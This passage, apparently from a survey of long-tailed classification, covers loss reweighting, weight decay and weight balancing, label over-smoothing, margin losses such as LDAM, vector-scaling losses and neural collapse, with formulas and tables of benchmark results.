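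According to *Position* (2026), Lyu and Li extended the result in 2020 to homogeneous deep networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. They also found that margins kept growing during training on MNIST and CIFAR images. The theorem does not cover every training method, and either Adam or a lasting penalty on large weights can lead to a different solution.

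### Tests on deep networks

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether real networks behave this way. They trained a convolutional network on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs from CIFAR-10, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, that number was no longer clearly related to the weights.

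Networks trained with different loss weights also tended to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of them gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks trained with the same loss weights but different random starting points. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first uses majority votes over nine runs, which removes some noise. The effect of the loss weights also faded in networks trained with Adam, and in the language model BERT when fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases.

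An L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the network's squared weights to the loss, restored some of the class weights' effect. In the small example above, such a penalty would stop w from growing, so the boundary would stay displaced. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, does not penalise large network weights and did not restore the effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales the activations inside the network, restored part of it for reasons that remain unclear. Byrd and Lipton object that a class weight's effect then depends on the strength of a seemingly unrelated penalty, which makes both hard to choose.

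*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) formally explains the fading effect of the weights in terms of margins and the bias of gradient descent. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that weights can still affect generalisation after a finite number of steps, through the margin and through the balance between the training and target distributions. Weights may therefore still help in practice, because training always stops after a finite number of steps.

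### Why weights help early in training

In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small convolutional network on four handwritten digits from MNIST, two with 100 images each and two with 10 each. With ordinary cross-entropy, the network learned to tell the two common digits apart by step 40, common digits from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits apart by step 183. With inverse-frequency weights, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

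They explain the order with an unconstrained feature model, which treats each training image's feature vector as a free variable. Training fits the logits to a matrix of target scores by least squares. Each column of the matrix represents one image, with 1 − 1/K for the correct class and −1/K for every other class. A singular value decomposition splits the matrix into independent patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. With two common and two rare classes, the matrix has three patterns, one for each distinction in the experiment.

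Starting from suitable small weights of size e^(−δ), the model has learned this fraction of a pattern with singular value σ at time t:

a(t) = 1 / (1 + (σ e^(2δ) − 1) e^(−2σt))

The fraction stays near zero for a while, then rises quickly to one. For very small starting weights, the time of this rise is proportional to 1/σ, so the model learns the strongest patterns first. If each common class has R times as many images as each rare class, the singular values are proportional to √R, √((R + 1)/2) and 1. For R = 10, this gives the following learning times, with the fastest pattern in each column set to 1:

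| Distinction | Singular value | Time without weights | Time with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common from common | 3.16 | 1 | 1 |
| Common from rare | 2.35 | 1.35 | 1.13 |
| Rare from rare | 1 | 3.16 | 1 |

The last column uses weights proportional to 1/√π_c, which offset the square root in the singular values. In this model, full inverse-frequency weights would reverse the order, so the rare classes would separate first. Without weights, the gap between the first and last learning times, divided by the first, is √R − 1, which grows from 2.2 at R = 10 to 9 at R = 100. With the square-root weights, it never exceeds √2 − 1 (about 0.41).

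The model predicts the order of the stages correctly but not their timing. If the first stage ends at step 40, it predicts the other two at about steps 54 and 126, well before the observed 150 and 183. This is not very surprising, because the real network was trained with cross-entropy and Adam, whereas the model assumes squared loss and gradient descent. The real network still learned in stages with Adam, so switching to Adam does not necessarily make a network learn all classes at the same speed.

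In the model, training reaches the same final logits with or without weights, which is consistent with the loss of effect described above. The benefit of weighting is speed, which matters when training ends before the network has learned the rare classes. However, stopping early also limits what the network learns about everything else.

### Weighting the whole network or only the last layer

On harder images, heavy weights can reduce accuracy long before their effect fades. Hasegawa and Sato (2023) trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance factor of 100 in *Exploring Weight Balancing on Long-Tailed Recognition Problem*. Inverse-frequency weights lowered accuracy from 38.5% to 26.1% and even lowered tail recall, from 11.9% to 5.6%.

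The weights also made the features worse at separating the classes. Fisher's discriminant ratio, the variance between classes divided by the variance within them, was 42 on test images with the ordinary loss and 24 with the weighted one. A few images from rare classes, given very large weights, may be a poor basis for training millions of parameters.

Reweighting seems to work better when it affects only the last layer. In *Rethinking Classifier Re-Training in Long-Tailed Recognition*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) froze a network that already had good features and retrained its last layer in several ways. On CIFAR-100-LT, the class-balanced loss, applied to a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class, raised accuracy from 48.4% to 53.3% and tail recall from 14.3% to 36.4%. Head recall fell from 78.7% to 70.9%.

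### Weight decay and weight balancing

Weight balancing, which Alshammari and colleagues proposed in 2022, trains a network in two stages. The first stage trains the whole network with ordinary cross-entropy and weight decay, an L2 penalty of (λ/2) × ‖w‖². The second stage freezes the features and retrains the last layer with the class-balanced loss, weight decay and an upper limit on the length of each classifier vector.

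Hasegawa and Sato took the method apart. These are their average test recalls (%) on CIFAR-100-LT:

| | Head | Medium | Tail | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 64.6 | 36.9 | 11.9 | 38.5 |
| With weight decay | 75.9 | 45.3 | 13.9 | 46.0 |
| With weight decay and prior correction | 70.7 | 45.7 | 30.9 | 49.6 |
| Weight balancing | 73.8 | 50.2 | 25.6 | 50.6 |

Weight decay alone raised overall accuracy by 7.5 points but tail recall by only 2. It also improved the features, raising Fisher's ratio on test images from 42 to 107. Correcting for the class priors then added another 17 points to tail recall.

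The second stage of weight balancing turns out to contain a correction of its own. Let μ_k be the average feature vector of class k, and suppose that these averages sum to zero. With inverse-frequency weights, each class contributes equally to the gradient. If weight decay also keeps the logits small, so that each class has a probability near 1/K, the gradient for the classifier vector w_k is zero when

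w_k ≈ (N̄ / (λN)) × μ_k

where N is the number of training examples and N̄ is the harmonic mean of the class sizes. The factor in front is the same for every class, so a class with longer feature vectors gets a longer classifier vector and larger logits. After the first stage, the average training features of head classes were only a fifth to a half as long as those of tail classes. The second stage therefore favours tail classes, much as an explicit prior correction would.

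This also explains why the class weights keep their effect here. Weight decay gives the last layer a finite solution, so the layer's weights do not move towards the maximum-margin solution. However, the approximation holds only when there are many classes or the imbalance is severe. On CIFAR-10-LT, which has ten classes, the second stage did not lengthen the tail classes' vectors.

Hasegawa and Sato therefore suggest replacing the second stage of training with an explicit correction, which normalises each classifier vector and multiplies it by a power of 1/π_c. With the same weight-decay features, this gave 50.8%, practically equal to weight balancing.

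### Regularisation and surplus common examples

An L2 penalty can also change whether surplus examples of a common class are useful. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *High Dimensional Binary Classification under Label Shift*, study this for linear discriminant analysis, which draws a straight boundary between two classes from their means and a shared covariance matrix. The classifier's direction is

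β = (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ (μ̂_0 − μ̂_1)

where μ̂_0 and μ̂_1 are the estimated class means, Σ̂ is the estimated covariance matrix, and λ is the strength of a penalty on the length of β. The test set is balanced.

With 100 features per input, 40 examples of each class and no penalty, adding common examples at first raises the error. It peaks near 60 common examples, where the total number of examples equals the number of features and the covariance matrix is almost impossible to invert reliably. Adding more then lowers the error. With other numbers of features, the first extra common examples help instead. A weak penalty (λ = 0.0001) preserves these patterns. With a strong penalty (λ = 1), the error always falls with the first extra common examples and rises once the imbalance becomes large.

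A prior correction would avoid part of that final rise without discarding any data, because the classifier's threshold still suits the training priors.

In small neural networks, error also fell and then rose as images of the more common class were added. With 500 images of one handwritten digit, error was lowest with about three times as many images of the other digit. For horses and deer from CIFAR-10, the best ratio was about 1.5. Discarding images of the common class to reach exact balance can therefore increase error, although these tests did not vary the penalty or correct for the priors.

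### Label over-smoothing

Sun and colleagues limit the logits through the labels instead of the weights. Ordinary training gives the correct class a target probability of 1 and all others 0, which the model can approach only by making its logits ever larger. Label smoothing moves a share δ of the target probability to a uniform distribution over all K classes:

- correct class: 1 − δ + δ/K
- every other class: δ/K

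A typical value of δ is 0.2. Sun and colleagues use 0.98 or 0.99 when retraining the last layer, and call this label over-smoothing. With 100 classes and δ = 0.98, the correct class has a target of 0.0298 and each other class 0.0098. The loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by log(0.0298/0.0098), or about 1.1. Larger gaps raise the loss, so the method penalises confidence for common and rare classes alike. It does not require the class frequencies.

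| Accuracy (%) | Weight balancing | Label over-smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT, imbalance factor 100 | 53.4 | 54.9 |
| ImageNet-LT | 53.9 | 54.4 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 70.2 | 70.8 |

On ImageNet-LT, tail recall rose from 41.5% to 42.3%. These gains are small, and some may not be reliable. Hasegawa and Sato measured 50.6% for weight balancing on CIFAR-100-LT, almost 3 points below the figure in this table, so differences in training can matter more than the choice between the two methods.

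The advantage also depends on the features. When Sun and colleagues started from a network trained with plain cross-entropy, over-smoothing reached 45.2% and retraining with Balanced Softmax reached 45.0%.

### Flat minima and reserved parameters

Another group of methods tries to find a solution that still works when the network's weights change slightly. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) does this by minimising the worst loss within a small distance ρ of the current weights θ:

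max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + ε)

Sharpness-aware minimisation takes a short step uphill along the gradient of the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that to update the original weights. This penalises sharp minima, where a small change in the weights greatly increases the loss. On long-tailed data, common classes dominate the uphill direction, so the solution may still be sharp for rare classes.

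Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Long-Tailed Learning via Loss Landscape Geometry*, therefore compute a separate uphill step for each of several groups of classes, after removing the part that points along the overall gradient. They also observed that tail-class features were best partway through training and then got worse. To prevent this, they add a second penalty that discourages the network from moving away from weights that worked well for each group.

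Both penalties were added to balanced contrastive learning (BCL), which also trains the network to place images of the same class close together. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT from 51.9% to 53.2%, and tail recall from 32.9% to 34.9%. Ordinary SAM already reached a tail recall of 34.5%, so the grouping added little for rare classes, though it helped the other classes.

With plain cross-entropy, the two penalties raised head recall from 65.2% to 71.8% but tail recall only from 9.1% to 9.7%. Weight decay showed the same pattern. Better regularisation improved the network, but the tail classes gained very little without a correction for class frequencies as well.

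Luo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Long-tailed Recognition with Model Rebalancing*, instead try to reserve part of the network for rare classes. They write each weight matrix as W + BA, where BA is a product of two thin matrices and so has few parameters of its own. For an image of class y, the penalty is

π_y × ‖logits with BA − logits without BA‖²

Common classes have a larger π_y, so the penalty mainly limits BA's effect on their images. The penalty's strength rises from zero to a peak halfway through training, then falls back to zero. After training, W and BA are merged into a single matrix, so the finished network is no larger or slower.

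| Test recall (%) | Head | Medium | Tail | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT, logit adjustment | 65.3 | 51.7 | 31.9 | 50.5 |
| With model rebalancing | 65.3 | 52.3 | 33.6 | 51.2 |
| Places-LT, logit adjustment | 42.0 | 40.3 | 27.4 | 38.4 |
| With model rebalancing | 39.5 | 42.0 | 30.6 | 39.5 |

On CIFAR-100-LT, accuracy rose on the tail classes without falling on the head classes. On Places-LT, part of the tail's gain came from giving up accuracy on the head, a trade that a larger logit-adjustment coefficient might also have achieved. In a timing test, training took 21 minutes instead of 14. On two other image datasets, splitting the matrices without the penalty brought almost no improvement, so the penalty appears to be responsible for the gains there.

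### How far ordinary tuning can go

In *Simplifying Neural Network Training Under Class Imbalance*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2023) found that special methods may not be needed. They tuned the batch size, data augmentation, optimiser and label smoothing of a standard training procedure, and matched the best results of methods designed for imbalance.

Later results support part of this claim. On CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance factor of 100, Chen and colleagues list 38.3% accuracy for cross-entropy with a ResNet-32, whereas Luo and colleagues report 44.1% with the same type of network. This difference of almost 6 points between two versions of the baseline is several times larger than the 0.7 to 1.5 points that the newest regularisers gained over strong competitors on this benchmark. A new method that beats only a poorly tuned baseline may therefore be no better than a well-tuned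 one.

The weight-decay experiments are less favourable to the idea that tuning is enough. Sun and colleagues' baseline had good features and 48.4% overall accuracy, but it recognised only 14% of tail images. Subtracting the log priors from the same network's logits raised tail recall to 31% and overall accuracy to 52.5%. These results do not directly test Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues' recipe, which tunes several other settings, but they suggest tuning the ordinary network first, then correcting for the priors, and only then checking whether a special regulariser adds anything.

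## Giving rare classes larger margins

Most of the regularisers above helped common classes more than rare ones. A margin loss can regularise each class by a different amount. The margin of a training example is the logit of its correct class minus the highest other logit, and a margin loss pushes this margin towards a target.

### Why a margin should matter more for a rare class

Five photographs of a leopard show only a few of the ways a leopard can look. If the boundary between leopards and cats passes close to those five images in feature space, many new leopard images will fall on the wrong side of it. Moving the boundary further away puts more of them on the correct side. A thousand photographs of cats already cover most of what cats look like, so the boundary can pass closer to them with less risk of misclassifying new cat images.

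Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, put this into a bound. If the network classifies every training example correctly, then with high probability its test error on class c is at most about

(1/γ_c) × √(M/n_c) + (log N)/√n_c

Here γ_c is the smallest margin of any training example in class c, n_c is the size of the class, N is the total number of examples, and M measures how complex the network's functions can be. At equal margins, the first term is ten times larger for a class with 50 examples than for one with 5,000, and a larger γ_c for the smaller class offsets this.

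### One margin for every class

Margin losses were already common in face recognition, where each person is a class. Methods such as CosFace and ArcFace scale every feature vector and classifier vector to length one, so that each logit depends only on the angle θ_c between them. CosFace then subtracts a constant m from the cosine for the correct class during training:

z_y = s × (cos θ_y − m)

The fixed scale s is needed because cosines lie between −1 and 1, a range too narrow for softmax to give confident predictions. ArcFace adds the constant to the angle instead. Both methods make the task harder in training than in use, which pulls images of the same person together and pushes images of different people apart.

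However, the constant is the same for every class. With two classes, equal margins put the boundary midway between the closest examples of each, whether a class has 50 examples or 5,000.

### The LDAM rule

The label-distribution-aware margin loss (LDAM) of Cao and colleagues sets the margin from the class size. They derive the rule for two classes. Changing the bias moves the boundary without turning it, so whatever one class gains in margin the other loses, and the sum γ_1 + γ_2 = β stays fixed. Dropping the smaller term of the bound and the shared factor √M leaves

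1/(γ_1 √n_1) + 1/(γ_2 √n_2)

Substituting γ_2 = β − γ_1 and setting the derivative to zero gives

γ_1² √n_1 = γ_2² √n_2

and taking square roots shows that γ_c × n_c^(1/4) must be the same for both classes. The best margins are therefore

γ_c = C / n_c^(1/4)

for some constant C. For classes of 5,000 and 50 examples, the fourth roots are 8.41 and 2.66. Cao and colleagues choose C so that the largest margin is 0.5, which here makes C equal to 1.33:

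| Class size | Fourth root | LDAM margin | Equal margins with the same sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8.41 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 2.66 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The rare class gets 3.2 times the common class's margin (3.2 is the fourth root of 100). Compared with equal margins, this doubles the common class's term in the bound but cuts the rare class's much larger term by a third, so the sum falls by about a fifth.

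With more than two classes, LDAM uses the same formula and subtracts the margin from the correct logit in the training loss:

−log [ exp(z_y − γ_y) / (exp(z_y − γ_y) + Σ_(c≠y) exp(z_c)) ]

As in face recognition, the feature and classifier vectors have length one.

LDAM resembles Balanced Softmax, which also shifts logits by an amount that depends on class size. But in Balanced Softmax, the extra margin depends on the sizes of both classes being compared. For an example from the class of 50, the correct logit must exceed the logit for the class of 5,000 by an extra log 100, or 4.6, but needs no extra margin over the logit for another class of 50. LDAM uses the same margin of 0.50 in both cases. Between two classes of 50, LDAM's margins push the boundary equally in opposite directions, so it stays in the middle.

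The power of one quarter is also less certain than it appears from the derivation. It depends on a bound that scales as 1/√n_c, and Cao and colleagues note that a tighter bound may hold for large networks. The best power would then be one third, and the margins for classes with 5,000 and 50 examples would differ by a factor of 4.6.

### The two-stage schedule

Cao and colleagues combined LDAM with deferred reweighting. The network first trains without class weights. When the learning rate drops late in training, the loss starts to weight each class by the inverse of its size. This happens after 160 of 200 passes through the data on CIFAR, and after 60 of 90 on iNaturalist.

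Delaying the class weights protects the features. Cao and colleagues trained networks with ordinary loss, class weights or resampling until the drop in learning rate, then fitted new linear classifiers to their features using balanced data. The features from ordinary training were best. This agrees with the experiments by Hasegawa and Sato, in which heavy weights harmed the features. Because the learning rate is low in the second stage, class weights introduced then mostly move the boundaries. Deferred resampling worked about as well as deferred weighting.

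The study tested the margin and the schedule each alone. These are accuracies (%) on balanced test data. The first three datasets have an imbalance factor of 100. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of small images.

| | CIFAR-10-LT | CIFAR-100-LT | Tiny ImageNet | iNaturalist 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.4 | 38.3 | 33.8 | 57.1 |
| LDAM | 73.4 | 39.6 | 36.0 | 64.6 |
| Cross-entropy, deferred weights | 74.9 | 40.7 | 35.4 | 63.7 |
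| Equal margins, deferred weights | 75.1 | 40.5 | – | – |
| LDAM, deferred weights | 77.0 | 42.0 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

The schedule alone gained more than LDAM alone on the two CIFAR datasets, and slightly less on the other two. Together they gained more than either alone. A result for "LDAM" that includes the schedule is therefore weak evidence about the margin's effect.

The row with equal margins is the most useful control because it shows that the gain comes from varying the margin with class size, and that a margin by itself contributes almost nothing. Adding the same margin to every class changed accuracy by 0.2 points or less, while making the margin depend on class size added 2.0 points on CIFAR-10-LT and 1.5 on CIFAR-100-LT. The difference was more than 4 points in versions of these datasets where half the classes were equally common and the other half equally rare.

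Cao and colleagues also tried a two-class problem, for which the derivation holds. They removed 90% of the negative reviews from a set of film reviews and trained a text classifier on the rest. Recall on negative reviews was 29% with ordinary training, 58% with class weights and 69% with LDAM and deferred weights. Recall on positive reviews fell only from 97% to 95%.

None of these comparisons includes a prior correction, which came later. Much of the gain in the two-class derivation comes from moving the boundary towards the common class, and subtracting the log prior does that too. Terven and colleagues compared the two approaches on CIFAR-100-LT with the same network. LDAM with deferred weights reached 39.8% accuracy overall and 14.4% on tail classes, while Balanced Softmax, a prior correction, reached 40.7% and 19.9%. The overall difference is within the variation between runs, but the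 difference on tail classes is large.

If the class frequencies at test time are known and unequal, LDAM can account for them by making the margin proportional to (n'_c/n_c)^(1/4), where n'_c is the number of test examples in class c. On CIFAR-10-LT with a long-tailed test set whose classes were in a different order of frequency, this version scored 86% and 87% for two random orders, compared with 69% and 72% for ordinary training. Again, the study did not test how much of this improvement a plain prior correction would have achieved.

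### LDAM below ordinary softmax

Zhu and colleagues trained LDAM again alongside ordinary softmax and several other methods. On ImageNet-LT it raised average recall from 44.9% to 50.7%, close to Balanced Softmax. But it lowered recall from 22.7% to 21.2% on Places-LT and from 64.7% to 60.8% on iNaturalist 2018. (A later section uses the full comparison.)

On Places-LT, LDAM raised tail recall by 1.6 points but lowered recall on head and medium classes by about 2 points each. On iNaturalist, it lowered recall in all three groups, including the tail, with a drop of 11 points on head classes.

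The iNaturalist result seems to contradict the original study, in which LDAM alone gained 7.4 points. LDAM reached 64.6% in that study, almost the same as the 64.7% that Zhu and colleagues got from ordinary softmax with a longer training schedule. The original gain may therefore have come partly from a weak baseline, though that would not explain why LDAM fell below the stronger baseline. Margin size could be another reason, since Cao and colleagues lowered the largest margin from 0.5 to 0.3 for iNaturalist.

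The derivation may also be at fault. Zhu and colleagues repeat an objection by Ren and colleagues that a rule derived for two classes may not suit many classes. With 8,142 species, most of the species easily confused with a rare one may also be rare, and giving both species in such a pair a larger margin does not help place the boundary between them.

### Shifts fade, factors do not

LDAM and Balanced Softmax both add a constant to a logit. Like a class weight, this constant loses its effect when a network keeps training after it has fitted every example. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (Kini, Oymak and colleagues, 2021) proves this for linear classifiers and shows that multiplying the logit behaves differently.

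For two classes, let s be the score in favour of the correct class, so that a positive s means a correct prediction. Their loss for an example of class y is

ω_y × log(1 + exp(ι_y − a_y × s))

where ω_y is a class weight, ι_y a shift and a_y a factor. Suppose that a linear classifier can separate the classes, and minimise the total loss while limiting the length of the weight vector. As the limit grows, the direction of the weight vector approaches that of the shortest vector for which

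- every rare example has a score s of at least a_common/a_rare
- every common example has a score s of at least 1

The factors affect the final boundary, but the weights ω and the shifts ι do not appear and so have no effect on it. For the rare class to have three times the margin of the common class, its factor must be a third as large.

A smaller factor gives a class a larger margin because its examples need larger scores before their loss becomes small. Late in training, each example's influence on the boundary is roughly exp(ι_y − a_y × s). The influences of the closest examples of the two classes balance when a_rare × s_rare is about equal to a_common × s_common, up to an additive constant. As the scores grow, the constant becomes negligible, and the ratio of the two scores approaches the inverse of the ratio of their factors.

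The two-point example from the previous section shows both effects. A common example lies at −1 and a rare one at +1, and the boundary starts to form between them. The table gives its position under gradient descent on the exponential loss, when the rare example gets a shift of log 9, a factor of 1/3, or both:

| Training time | Shift only | Factor only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.46 | +0.29 | −0.50 |
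| 100 | −0.17 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 10,000 | −0.10 | −0.40 | −0.50 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.07 | −0.44 | −0.50 |

The shift takes effect immediately, but its effect then fades towards zero. With the factor, the boundary starts on the wrong side, at +0.29, closer to the rare example. It ends near −0.50, three times as far from the rare example as from the common one.

Kini and colleagues explain this early harm. When all scores are zero, the gradient with factors a_y equals that of a loss with class weights a_y. The rare class has the smaller factor, so its examples count for less at the start. A shift in favour of the rare class can cancel this effect. The cancellation is exact in the table because I chose the numbers to make it so.

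 The general result is only that a suitable shift speeds up the start.

They therefore combine the two in the vector-scaling loss, which for many classes is

−ω_y × log [ exp(a_y z_y + ι_y) / Σ_c exp(a_c z_c + ι_c) ]

The combined loss becomes the logit-adjusted loss when all factors equal one, and an earlier loss by Ye and colleagues, which uses factors alone, when all shifts equal zero. On artificial data in which 10% of the examples were rare, additive adjustment had the same balanced error as an ordinary maximum-margin classifier once training error had reached zero, while well-chosen factors gave a lower balanced error. Kini and colleagues also report that the combined loss outperformed earlier losses on benchmark datasets.

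The theorem covers linear classifiers whose scores can grow without limit. LDAM computes its logits from cosines, which are bounded, so its margins need not fade in the same way.

Factors carry a risk of their own when a class is extremely rare. *Ultra-imbalanced classification guided by statistical information* (2024) warns that rare examples are then likely to have negative margins, meaning that the model still misclassifies them. For such an example, a smaller factor lowers the loss and so weakens the push to correct the mistake. (A later section covers multiplying logits after training.)

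### Classes of equal size can differ in difficulty

All these rules use class size to measure how much help a class needs, but accuracy can differ widely even between classes of similar size. In *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined a ResNet-50 trained on the full ImageNet, where all classes have roughly the same number of images. It recognised 100% of the test images in its best class and 16% in its worst. Poorly recognised classes also had more varied feature vectors.

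Their method sets the margin from the features. For class c, let μ_c be the average feature vector and s_c² the average squared distance from it. The part of their error bound that depends on the margins grows with

Σ_c (‖μ_c‖² + s_c²) / γ_c²

For a fixed average margin, this sum is smallest when γ_c is proportional to (‖μ_c‖² + s_c²)^(1/3). A class therefore gets twice the margin of another if its value of ‖μ_c‖² + s_c² is eight times as large. The loss applies the margin by dividing all logits by γ_y. For two classes, this is the same as using the factor 1/γ_y in the loss of Kini and colleagues. A second term in the loss penalises images of the same class whose feature vectors are too far apart.

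On the balanced version of CIFAR-100, with classes split into thirds by accuracy, the test accuracies (%) were:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 84.5 | 71.0 | 56.7 | 70.9 |
| LDAM | 84.7 | 71.2 | 57.0 | 71.1 |
| Equal margins | 84.6 | 70.8 | 56.5 | 70.6 |
| Margins set from features | 85.1 | 72.9 | 60.4 | 72.8 |
| With the penalty on distances | 85.9 | 73.8 | 61.9 | 73.9 |

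Because the class sizes are equal here, LDAM gives every class the same margin, and it gained almost nothing. Margins set from the features raised accuracy on hard classes by 3.7 points without lowering it on easy ones. On ImageNet, starting from a pretrained network, the full method raised accuracy on hard classes from 56.4% to 59.6%.

The bracketed term in the rule is the average squared length of a class's feature vectors, so it reflects their length as well as their spread. If the network scales all feature vectors to length one, this average is one for every class, so every class gets the same margin. For such networks, the researchers measure length with a different norm.

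These experiments used balanced data, so they do not show that the rule helps rare classes. Five training images give a poor estimate of how varied a class is, and a network that has memorised them may place their features close together even if those of new images from the class would be widely spread.

Two other methods combine difficulty with class size. In *Difficulty-aware Balancing Margin Loss for Long-tailed Recognition*, Son, Koo and colleagues (2025) add one margin for each class, based on its frequency, and another for each hard example, based on its difficulty. They report consistent improvements on long-tailed benchmarks when they add the loss to existing methods. The class margin is probably necessary, because difficulty alone does not pick out rare classes. Head classes also contain many hard examples, as Zhu and colleagues point out in *Generalised Balanced Softmax*.

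The other method detects security flaws in program code. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *MARGIN*, observe that some types of flaw are hard to learn for reasons unrelated to how often they occur. Freeing the same block of memory twice looks much the same in most programs, whereas code that reads or writes outside a block of memory can take many forms. Their method estimates how tightly each class's feature vectors cluster around a common direction and adapts the margins accordingly. They report better detection and classification than strong baselines on several public datasets, especially the more imbalanced ones.

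### Synthetic points near the boundary

Another way to enforce a margin is to train the network to correctly classify artificial examples close to the boundary. Terven and colleagues used this method, which they call counterfactual boundary risk minimisation (CBRM), to generate the artificial points that lowered tail recall in the retraining experiment described earlier. Their analysis of why it failed identifies two problems that could affect other margin methods.

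For each training image, the method:

1. Finds the wrong class with the highest logit, the "hardest negative".
2. Moves the image's feature vector in the direction that leads from a typical example of its own class to a typical example of the wrong class.
3. Searches for the point where the two logits are about equal, and adds a little noise.
4. Penalises the network if the correct class does not win at this point by a target margin of 0.2 + 0.05 × log(n_max/n_y), where n_max is the size of the largest class.

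For the smallest class in CIFAR-100-LT, the target is 0.43.

The first problem was that the original code compared the target margin, which was meant for cosines, with the difference between the network's logits, which are cosines multiplied by 30. This made the gradients about 30 times as large as intended. When the penalty switched on, the training loss jumped nearly a hundredfold and accuracy fell from about 40% to 24%. Computing the margin from the cosines stopped the collapse. Anyone who adds a margin to a network with normalised features should check whether it applies before or after the scaling.

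The second problem remained after this fix: tail recall was still more than 4 points lower than without the artificial points, although overall accuracy hardly changed. Terven and colleagues argue that the hardest negative for a rare-class image is often a head class. The artificial point then lies near a region full of head-class examples, and requiring a margin there pulls the rare class's classifier vector towards that region. Reducing the weight of the penalty or searching over a shorter distance did not restore tail recall.

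Choosing the wrong class at random instead gave a tail recall of 26.1%, which supports this explanation. But this result comes from a single run, and the 1-point gain over retraining without artificial points is about as large as the variation between runs.

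## Measuring how classes are arranged in feature space

The failed experiment with artificial points suggests that a rare class's classifier vector can end up too close to a head class. Measuring the angles, lengths and spread of a trained network's vectors can show whether this has happened. Researchers usually compare these measurements with a very regular arrangement that appears when networks train for a long time on balanced data.

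### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied networks that kept training after they had classified every training example correctly. They found four properties, which they called neural collapse:

1. The feature vectors of each class shrink to a single point, the class mean.
2. The class means, measured from their common centre, have equal lengths and equal pairwise angles, and these angles are as large as possible. This is a simplex equiangular tight frame (ETF).
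3. Each classifier vector points in the same direction as its class mean.
4. The network assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

Neural collapse is a matter of degree. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that its properties begin to appear before the training error reaches zero and then strengthen gradually.

In an ETF of K vectors, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(K − 1). To see why, give each vector length one. The vectors sum to zero because they start from their common centre, and the squared length of their sum is

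K + K(K − 1) × cosine = 0

Solving for the cosine gives −1/(K − 1). The angles cannot all be larger than the one with this cosine, because the squared length of the sum would then be negative.

With 3 classes the cosine is −1/2, so the vectors lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. With 100 classes it is −1/99, an angle of about 90.6 degrees, so the vectors of the ETF are almost at right angles. Two random vectors in 512 dimensions, a common size for feature vectors, are also usually within 5 degrees of a right angle, so an average angle near 90 degrees is weak evidence that training has produced an ETF.

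An ETF of K vectors also needs at least K − 1 dimensions. Hwang, Hur and Kim (2026), in *Full Collapse Is Suboptimal*, note that a ResNet-50 has only 2,048 features, so it cannot form an ETF for the 8,142 species in iNaturalist 2018.

### The unconstrained feature model and minority collapse

Most theory about this arrangement uses an unconstrained feature model, like the one that explained the order of learning in an earlier section. With each training example's feature vector h_i free to vary, this version minimises

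(1/N) Σ_i loss(i) + (λ_W/2) Σ_c ‖w_c‖² + (λ_H/2) Σ_i ‖h_i‖²

where loss(i) is the cross-entropy loss of example i, and λ_W and λ_H set the strength of the penalties on classifier vectors and feature vectors. The idea is that a large enough network can place its training images anywhere it likes. The model therefore ignores what the images look like, so it cannot predict that two similar species will have similar features.

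*Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) uses a close variant that caps the average squared lengths instead of penalising them. The paper proves that with balanced data, every optimum of the model shows neural collapse.

With imbalanced data, only the first property holds in general. The features of a class still shrink to one point because, for fixed classifier vectors, every example of the class has the same optimisation problem, which has a single solution. But the class means no longer form an ETF, and the classifier vectors no longer align with them.

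Fang and colleagues solved the model numerically for datasets with two class sizes. As the imbalance ratio grew, the classifier vectors of the rare classes moved closer together, and above a certain finite ratio they coincided, which is called minority collapse. The model then gives all rare classes the same probability for any input, so it cannot distinguish between them.

Minority collapse therefore shows up as low recall on tail-class training images. The Places-LT network described earlier recognised most of its tail-class training images, so it cannot have undergone minority collapse.

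The extreme case is a class with a classifier vector but no training images. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, prove that the vectors of all such classes coincide, at right angles to those of the other classes. (They also prove that averaging the loss class by class restores the ETF in theory, an approach covered in the next section.)

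### When minority collapse begins

Fang and colleagues proved minority collapse only in the limit of infinite imbalance. Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, found the exact threshold. Suppose there are k_A common classes with n_A examples each and k_B rare classes with n_B examples each, so that N = k_A n_A + k_B n_B. Let λ = √(λ_W λ_H) be the overall strength of the penalties. The rare classes collapse when

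λ ≥ √n_B / N

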